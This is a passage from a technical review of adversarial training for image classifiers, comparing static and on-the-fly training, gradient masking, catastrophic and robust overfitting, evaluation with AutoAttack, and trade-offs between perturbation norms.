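Static training was much worse than no defence. This fits the two-pixel example, in which the static model learned to treat the perturbation as a clue to the label, though Rivas and Frank did not test this explanation. Testing on clean data would not have revealed the problem in the neural network, whose static version had the highest clean balanced accuracy of the three, at 78.61%. Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the static models, so it is unclear how much the results varied between runs, but a gap of 70 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

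Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network on 50,000 stored examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The retrained network classified 90.13% of unseen stored examples correctly, but a new DeepFool attack fooled it 99% of the time. They found the same pattern with the Carlini-Wagner attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neither attack limits the size of its changes, so both would probably also fool a much more robust network. A fairer test would have measured whether fooling the network now took larger changes.

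### Where static examples do help

Thakur and colleagues also found that retraining worked against an attack that uses a neural network to produce one fixed pattern, which fools the classifier when added to almost any image. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the original network 82% of the time. After the network was retrained on 50,000 stored examples, a new attack of the same kind succeeded only 13% of the time. Retraining on just 9,000 examples lowered the figure to 26%. The defence may have held because the attacker has much less freedom when one pattern has to work on every image than when each image gets its own perturbation.

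*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reports partial success from combining what it calls static adversarial training with a training method designed to get more out of a limited set of altered images. The trained model's robustness score was 89.13 on images made against the undefended model and 78.61 on images made against itself, compared with 58.03 for the undefended model. About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore remained when the attack targeted the trained model.

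The advantage of static examples is that the model being trained cannot weaken them. When FGSM examples are generated during training, the model can lower its loss through gradient masking, which makes FGSM produce harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by adding examples generated from other models that are already trained. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, is designed to protect against transfer attacks, not against an attacker with full access to the model.

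*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared a version of this method with training against an adversary that changes as the model does. The changing adversary generally gave better accuracy under white-box attacks, but neither approach was clearly better under black-box attacks. A family trained on static examples from $f_0$ may therefore be a reasonable defence against someone who can only attack $f_0$, but it is a poor defence against someone who obtains the family's own weights.

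### What "pre-trained" means

Luo and colleagues describe each of their defensive models as "pre-trained and saved prior to experimentation". Here "pre-trained" means only that training ends before the model is used. When an input arrives, the system loads the saved weights and does no further learning. The term doesn't indicate whether the training was static or on-the-fly, or what weights it started from.

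Elsewhere in machine learning, "pre-trained" usually means already trained on other data. In *Elytra*, for example, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) start with two image models pre-trained on ImageNet-22K, a large general collection of photographs. They train these models first on clean pictures of traffic signs and then on adversarial examples. Such pre-training involves no attack, so it does not make a model attack-specific.

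A developer may also start adversarial training from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights for the same task. Starting from $f_0$ means the model does not have to relearn the task. Starting from a checkpoint that is already robust can save more time, but it makes the model's label ambiguous. A "PGD model" that began as an FGSM model has trained on both attacks, and testing the finished model cannot show which attack made it robust.

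The developer must also decide which checkpoint to save. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training. Rivas and Frank similarly kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on attacked validation data. When an attack-specific model is selected this way, the chosen attack affects the saved weights through both training and checkpoint selection.

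The weights do not record the full attack recipe, the starting checkpoint, or the input scaling the model requires, so a useful entry in a family also needs these. Without them, nobody can repeat the test that the model was meant to pass.

### What training costs

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mostly on how many times the attack runs the model. An ordinary weight update takes one gradient pass, which consists of a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Generating FGSM examples on the fly adds one gradient pass per update, and PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$. SPSA adds no backward passes, but with $n$ direction pairs and $K$ steps it adds $2nK$ forward passes, or 1,280 when $n = 64$ and $K = 10$.

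An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. On-the-fly training pays for the attack again in every epoch, whereas a static set pays for it once. For a single training image over 200 epochs, the attack alone costs:

| Attack | Static | On-the-fly |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient pass | 200 gradient passes |
| 10-step PGD | 10 gradient passes | 2,000 gradient passes |
| 10-step SPSA, $n = 64$ | 1,280 forward passes | 256,000 forward passes |

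The weight updates take another 200 gradient passes in every case. Static PGD therefore adds only 5% to ordinary training time, while on-the-fly PGD multiplies it by 11. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so 1,280 forward passes take about as long as 427 gradient passes. Static SPSA thus roughly triples training time, and on-the-fly SPSA multiplies it by more than 400.

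Mendonça and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with on-the-fly 20-step PGD in about 20,200 seconds, or 5.6 hours, on two GTX-1080 graphics cards. Leaving half of the examples out of the weight updates shortened training by only 2%, because computing the attack takes about 20 of every 21 gradient passes. At the same speed, on-the-fly SPSA with $n = 64$ and $K = 10$ would take nearly five days.

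A static set also takes up a little disk space. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 occupy about 154 megabytes at one byte per colour value, and each attack in the family needs one altered copy. Much of the appeal of static training is probably that it takes little storage and effort, since a developer can generate the copies once and then use ordinary training code.

### SPSA is mostly a test

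Few researchers train on SPSA examples, though Luo and colleagues do. Researchers normally use SPSA only in evaluation, to check that a model's robustness is not merely gradient masking. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) uses PGD for training and SPSA for evaluation. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does the same, and its SPSA test uses 100 steps with 256 samples per step. If each sample is a pair of probes, the test requires 51,200 forward passes per image, 40 times as many as in the example above.

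Even testing can require too much computation to do in full. For this reason, *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) ran SPSA with 2,048 samples per step on only 1,000 images from each dataset.

Besides the computation it requires, another reason not to train with SPSA is that a developer can usually compute the model's gradient exactly. SPSA would make sense for training mainly if part of the system had no usable gradient, like the JPEG defence that Uesato and colleagues attacked.

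Recent attack-specific models tend to be trained against other attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trains separate versions of five deepfake image detectors against PGD, FGSM and FPBA. The hardened models in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) are trained only against FGSM.

### Small adapters instead of full copies

Training and storing a full model for each attack takes more resources as the models get larger. Elytra replaces these separate models with one shared model and a small add-on for each attack. Neddo and colleagues compare the add-ons to security patches. Each add-on uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them.

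Much of a network's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + AB$, where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. Only $A$ and $B$, together called an adapter, change during training. For example, a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights. If $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, as Neddo and colleagues chose, the adapter has 24,576 weights, or about 4% as many. The system can switch from one attack-specific model to another by swapping only the adapters.

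Neddo and colleagues tested two vision transformers, ViT (86 million weights) and Swin (88 million), on 21 classes of traffic sign. They trained a separate adapter against each of FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, all with a budget of 8/255, and against each of two patch attacks, which place a sticker-like square or circular pattern on part of the image. An adapter had 99.7% fewer weights to train than the model did when retrained with only three layers frozen, and it trained up to 15 times faster.

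The accuracies before and after adding the adapter trained for each attack were:

| Attack | ViT before | ViT after | Swin before | Swin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.76% | 98.27% | 92.88% | 99.11% |
| PGD | 75.14% | 98.38% | 89.01% | 99.05% |
| Square patch | 89.14% | 98.45% | 76.32% | 98.83% |
| Circular patch | 94.33% | 98.77% | 84.48% | 98.97% |
| AutoAttack | 73.65% | 97.92% | 83.37% | 98.98% |

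Every adapter also raised clean accuracy, from just under 98% to about 99%, although adversarial training usually lowers it.

These figures probably overstate the robustness of the patched models. Elytra's training formula is static because it computes the attack on the frozen base model and trains only the adapter on the result. Neddo and colleagues do not describe running a new attack on a patched model, which is the test that $M_1$ failed. The "before" figures are also surprisingly high. On RobustBench, an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, while the unpatched ViT still gets 73.65% of the signs right. Traffic signs may be easier to classify, but a difference this large suggests that the attacks were much weaker than their names and settings imply. The experiment shows that a small adapter can learn to handle a fixed collection of altered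 images, but not that it would stop an attacker who has a copy of it.

Separately trained adapters also interfere with one another when a developer merges them. With all five merged, clean accuracy fell to 59.30% for ViT and 45.70% for Swin. When Neddo and colleagues instead trained the adapters in sequence, each on top of the ones before it, both models had clean accuracy above 99% and accuracy above 98% on every stored attack, in both of the opposite orders they tried. But each adapter after the first is trained to correct a model that already includes the earlier ones, so removing an early adapter or using a late one alone changes the model that the remaining adapters were trained to correct.

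## When training on one attack protects against another within the same limits

Because FGSM, PGD and SPSA usually search the same perturbation set, a model trained against PGD might make the FGSM and SPSA models unnecessary. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD training gives roughly this kind of protection. The argument has three steps:

1. The training attack finds nearly the worst perturbation in the set.
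2. The trained model keeps its loss low on what this attack finds, for new images as well as training images.
3. So no other algorithm that searches the same set does much better against the model.

For a single image, suppose that the training attack reaches a loss of at most $\tau$, and that this is within $\gamma$ of the highest loss in the set. Any other attack $B$ on the same set then reaches a loss $L_B$ with

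$$L_B \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \tau+\gamma.$$

If the cross-entropy loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. When $\tau+\gamma$ is below 0.69, no perturbation in the set can make the model misclassify that image, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

The gap $\gamma$ corresponds to what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The gap also depends on the weights, so an attack that comes close to the worst case on an undefended model can fall far short on the model that training produces, as happens with FGSM. The argument also requires on-the-fly training, because a static model is trained on perturbations computed for another model.

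### How close PGD comes to the worst case

The main evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss is that it reached similar losses from 100,000 random starting points. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss levelled off after a few steps and ended much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. This suggests that harmful perturbations occupy broad regions, which a search is unlikely to miss.

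But this experiment compares PGD only with itself. If a model's gradients were misleading, all 100,000 runs could fail in the same way. Methods that work differently from PGD provide a better check.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, ran such a check on small MNIST networks using mixed-integer linear programming, which can establish whether any perturbation in the set changes a small network's answer. At a budget of 0.1, a PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% in the exact calculation, so PGD missed a harmful perturbation on only about 1% of the images. The calculation took too long at 0.3, the budget used in training, and is infeasible for larger networks.

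For larger networks, the best evidence is that later attacks have improved little on PGD. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 45.8% under 20-step PGD to 44.04%. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function had left it at 46.8%. SPSA also added almost nothing to PGD in the tests by Uesato and colleagues.

Mądry and colleagues also compared three ways of training the same CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale:

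| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training protects against FGSM, but not vice versa. A narrower network showed the same pattern. After FGSM training, its accuracy was 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

The FGSM model reaches 95.1% accuracy on FGSM attacks, while the PGD model reaches only 56.1%. But anyone who can run FGSM on a model can also run PGD on it by computing a few more gradients, so this gap isn't a good reason to keep the FGSM model. The 95.1% is also suspicious because the FGSM model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

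### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports the same odd result on ImageNet. An Inception v3 model trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM examples with a budget of 8 (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%).

They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A model can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the attacked version made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. They also found that Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network had 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed these because ordinary errors on attacked digits outnumbered them.

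The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an attack that did not need the true label. They trained and tested another model with the FGSM variant that steps towards the least likely label. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are harder to predict.

This may not be the full explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in attacks that don't use the true label and treats it as a natural result of adversarial training.

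Removing the leak does not make single-step training protect against iterative attacks. A model trained on the least-likely-label variant had 73.9% accuracy under that attack at a budget of 16, but only 1.5% when the attack took many small steps, compared with 0.7% for the undefended model. The trained model did slightly worse than the undefended one under an iterative attack that used the true label, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

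### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues explain this failure by pointing out that single-step training has two very different good solutions. In one, the model is robust, so the loss is low everywhere in the set. In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum,

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ is the image that FGSM produces. Its loss is low because FGSM fails to find much more harmful perturbations that still exist. Training rewards both solutions equally because it measures only the loss on the left. In the notation above, $\tau$ is small in both cases, but $\gamma$ is large in the second.

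Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second solution in the single-step-trained Inception v3. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so they had become almost perpendicular. The gradient was larger on average in the trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, but it no longer pointed towards the harmful perturbations.

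Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the undefended Inception v3. Besides fitting the network to one kind of pattern, training had therefore changed it so that the attack produced less harmful patterns.

An example with a single pixel shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose that changing the pixel by $d$, where $d$ may lie between −1 and 1, raises the loss by

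$$L(d) = d - 0.05\sin(40d).$$

Apart from a small ripple, the loss rises steadily with $d$, and the best attack is $d=1$, where $L$ is 0.96. But the slope is $1-2\cos(40d)$, which is −1 at the original image, so FGSM moves the pixel the wrong way, to $d=-1$, where $L$ is −0.96. PGD with steps of 0.25 also fails from this starting point because it alternates between 0 and −0.25.

The slope has the right sign at about two thirds of the points in the range, so a random first step would probably help. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called R+FGSM:

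$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The vector $z$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ is the part of the budget that the random step uses. The attack still needs only one gradient. For ImageNet, they applied the same random step to the least-likely-label variant, with a budget of 16/256 and $\alpha$ set to half of it. The error rates were:

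| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Single-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Two gradient steps work best for attacking the undefended network, but against the trained network, a random first step works better than one that follows the gradient. Starting with a random step removes most of the trained network's apparent robustness.

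Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the improved attack, R+FGSM, until it classified over 90% of those examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%.

SPSA can expose gradient masking because it compares losses at points some distance apart. In the one-pixel example with $h=0.1$, $L$ is 0.138 on one side of the original image and −0.138 on the other, so the estimated slope is $0.276/0.2 = 1.38$, which has the correct sign. But $h$ must be large enough for the probes to reach past the ripple. With $h=0.001$, SPSA would estimate a slope of −1 and fail as FGSM does.

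SPSA exposed this kind of weakness in the JPEG defence described earlier. If SPSA beats PGD by a wide margin, the gradients are probably misleading. Masking is still possible without such a margin, since SPSA may have used too few directions or an unsuitable $h$.

PGD training does not rule out masking either. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD has a first layer that compares pixels with fixed thresholds. When they attacked it with an $\ell_2$ budget, which they had not trained it for, PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even with changes large enough to alter which digit a person would see. An attack that used only the network's predicted labels showed that it was much more fragile than the PGD results suggested. They suspect that the thresholds mask the gradient.

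### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works for a while and then fails suddenly, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been nearly as good as PGD at finding perturbations that raise the loss, and training on it had produced real robustness.

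The remedy that Wong and colleagues proposed was to start FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set. They tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
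| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

With a random start and a step of 10/255, FGSM training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for PGD. PGD is 4.6 percentage points ahead in Wong and colleagues' table, although they describe the two as equally effective. For the random start, they draw each pixel's starting value from the whole allowed range, whereas the random step in R+FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount.

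Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that each perturbation moved every pixel by the full 8/255. This removed that variety, but accuracy under PGD was still 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random point moves the pixels by about 7/255 on average (root mean square). FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM without a random start gave 45.35% with a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, and 36.35% with a step of 8/255. They stopped training early in all three cases.

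A random start may only delay the failure of FGSM training until larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Stopping training early preserved some robustness at larger budgets, but at 16/255 robust accuracy was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

They then addressed the curvature of the loss directly. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the perturbation set:

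$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the set, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation, and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. It drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting begins. GradAlign adds a term to the training loss that rewards high alignment, and it prevented this overfitting at the larger budgets tested.

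### How the collapse happens

None of this explains why training does not recover after a collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

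Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss changes so little, gradient descent does almost nothing to move the weights back.

A weak test can miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% when ten-step PGD was already defeating the network. Three such steps from the original image cannot reach the edge of the perturbation set.

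*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, a paper from April 2026, compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger. The idea resembles label leaking. It is also compatible with Pan's account of how the weights reach the bad solution, because it describes what the model has learned there.

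### Remedies and their scores

*SORA* (2026) groups the many remedies by strategy. Some add randomness, some penalise unwanted behaviour in the training loss, and others adjust the attack's step size during training. For example, *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that N-FGSM starts from stronger noise and omits the clipping. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations that earlier training steps produced.

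In Pan's remedy, the developer measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images after every epoch. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the developer replaces the current weights with the averaged weights. Pan applies this to an FGSM method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The resets do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the averaged weights eventually drift too.

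The scores below are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255. Pan took every score except the one for the new method from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 |
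| Pan's method | 50.45% ± 0.20 |
| PGD | 44.33% ± 0.08 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, usually one saved before the collapse. The large spread for random starts suggests that results vary greatly between runs.

The best FGSM methods match PGD training with averaged weights, and Pan's takes about half as long. But Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In one run of the base method, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images vanished, so the resets would not catch every failure.

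An "FGSM model" can therefore have no robustness to PGD or be about as robust as a PGD model. To get the more robust networks, the developer also uses PGD to choose the checkpoint and, in Pan's method, to decide when to reset the weights. Adding an FGSM model to the family gives either a model that largely duplicates the PGD model or, if the training fails, one that any attacker with its gradients can defeat.

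### Robust overfitting

Even a good search during training does not guarantee low loss on new images. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 show how large the gap can be:

| Network | Average loss on PGD examples in training | Test accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.11 | 43.7% |
| Wide | 0.0218 | 45.8% |

A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct label. Training had almost solved the min-max problem for the wide network's training images, but the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Its training loss was about 50 times lower than the narrow network's, but its robust accuracy was only 2.1 percentage points higher.

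By comparison, changing the attack made little difference. Increasing PGD from the seven steps used in training to 20 lowered the wide network's test accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, PGD training therefore protects against other attacks within the same limits nearly as well as against PGD. Its greater weakness is that it does not protect new images very well, even against PGD.

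Longer training can make this worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) report in *robust overfitting*, the code release for their paper, that robust performance on test images degrades significantly as training continues, and they recommend stopping early. Their networks, trained with ordinary PGD and early stopping, ranked fifth in an April 2020 AutoAttack comparison and first among defences that used no additional data.

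In catastrophic overfitting, the model suddenly fails against PGD, even on its training images, but still withstands FGSM. In robust overfitting, the model continues to do well on attacked training images while its accuracy on attacked test images gradually declines. Training with more PGD steps would help with catastrophic overfitting but would not cure robust overfitting.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes one explanation for both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting. According to this account, a model relies on cross-class features (visual features that several classes share) as it becomes robust and later stops using them, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in catastrophic overfitting. The evidence is that the measured similarity between different classes' features falls at the same time as robust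 accuracy, but this does not show that one causes the other.

### Measuring robustness with several attacks

Because any single attack can fail, researchers now usually test a model with several and count an image as safe only if none of them fools the model. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% under one attack and 62% under another. Its combined accuracy could be as high as 60%, if every image that fools it under the second attack also does so under the first, or as low as 22%, if the attacks fool it on entirely different images.

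AutoAttack, the standard test of this kind, runs four attacks in sequence. One of them, Square, uses no gradients, so it can check for gradient masking. On Pan's networks, Square and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack together changed the score by at most 0.02 percentage points after the two versions of PGD had run, as expected if the gradients were reliable.

The AutoAttack results also support training on a single strong attack. Croce and Hein evaluated most of the defences published by early 2020. Summarising their results, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that standard PGD training was the most robust, apart from methods that used extra data. The leading RobustBench entry scores 73.71%, far above the original PGD-trained network, but it is larger and was trained on extra synthetic images, so the difference does not measure the effect of a better training attack. The ResNet-18 scores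 of about 50% give a fairer idea of what training on one attack achieves without these additions.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) criticises AutoAttack for testing only one budget, not indicating how far its result is from the worst case, and using a fixed amount of computation. It proposes running several attacks that each look for the smallest harmful change to an image, and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. The estimated robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which this change is larger than $\varepsilon$, so one set of runs covers every budget.

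Scionis and colleagues select attacks by starting with none and repeatedly adding model evaluations to whichever attack improves the result most per evaluation. On 13 defences not used in this selection, the selected sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 under $\ell_\infty$. AutoAttack was better on the other three, so neither method reliably finds the worst case. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking.

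Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most defences tested only by attacks respond to specific attacks and typically fail against others. One of their examples is single-step training, which multi-step attacks defeated. The example is fair, but the claim is too strong for PGD training within a fixed set, because later attacks have lowered the original network's accuracy only slightly.

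Certified defences avoid the problem by proving that no perturbation within a set distance changes the model's answer, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Cullen and colleagues point out that such a proof doesn't show the answer is correct, and that an image can be certified even after an attacker has altered it. The exact methods also require a lot of computation and restrict the design of the network.

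Some recent work still relies on FGSM for both training and testing. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* asks AI agents to audit models that predict patient outcomes, some of which the developer hardened with FGSM training. FGSM robustness is one of four components of the security score, and none uses PGD. The agents compute the FGSM examples on a substitute model, so this is a transfer attack.

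For a logistic regression model, such as the study's baseline, FGSM with direct access would find the worst perturbation. For a nonlinear model, a high FGSM score could come from real robustness or from gradient masking. Another component of the score measures how many steps a label-only attack needs to change the model's answer, which might reveal some masking. Running PGD on any hardened model that has gradients would be a more direct test.

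## When robustness to one kind of perturbation fails against another kind

Training a model with PGD protects it fairly well against other attacks that use the same perturbation set, but not necessarily against attacks that use a different kind of perturbation.

### How little the perturbation sets overlap

On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a common $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 each allow perturbations that the other excludes. An image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

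Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, use these two budgets along with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12. The three allow very different changes:

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| $\ell_1$, 12 | 1 (black to white) | 1/255 |

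Geometry alone guarantees some robustness to other kinds of perturbation, and any more depends on what the model has learned. A model that withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to 0.5 also withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 2.3/255, because none of those changes has an $\ell_2$ norm above 0.5. Withstanding every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to $\ell_2$ changes up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

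Enlarging one set until it covers the other is impractical. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 would cover the $\ell_2$ set, but it would also let an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, which no model could classify.

The attack method has to change with the norm too. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, ordinary PGD changes only one input value per step, the one with the steepest slope. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore designed an $\ell_1$ attack called SLIDE, which steps along the signs of the largest gradient entries. If it keeps the top 1%, it changes about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image per step. They found that training with a fixed percentage did not give general $\ell_1$ robustness, so they drew the percentage at random for each attack.

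### A case in which no model can resist both

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They use a simple statistical model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input has $d+1$ features:

- The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of the $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

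One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but many of them together can predict it reliably. Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, so that $\eta = 0.02$. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, and its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.04$ can shift every weak feature slightly, which moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200. The same budget barely affects the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can spend all of it on the strong feature and reverse its sign, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. Two simple classifiers therefore have opposite weaknesses:

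| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack, budget 0.04 | $\ell_1$ attack, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Combining the two sources of evidence does not solve the problem. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1, the strong feature still points to +1 while the weak ones point to −1. If the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature of an input with label −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can distinguish the two cases, even though their correct labels differ.

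The proof turns this into a bound. Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that a classifier answers +1 when the strong feature comes from class +1 and the weak ones from class −1, and let $p_{-+}$ be the same probability with the classes swapped. Tramèr and Boneh show that the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad A_1 = \tfrac12\,(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}).$$

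The two accuracies always add up to 1, so any gain against one attack is an equal loss against the other. The average error under the two attacks is at least one half, and a classifier that always answers +1 achieves this minimum. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

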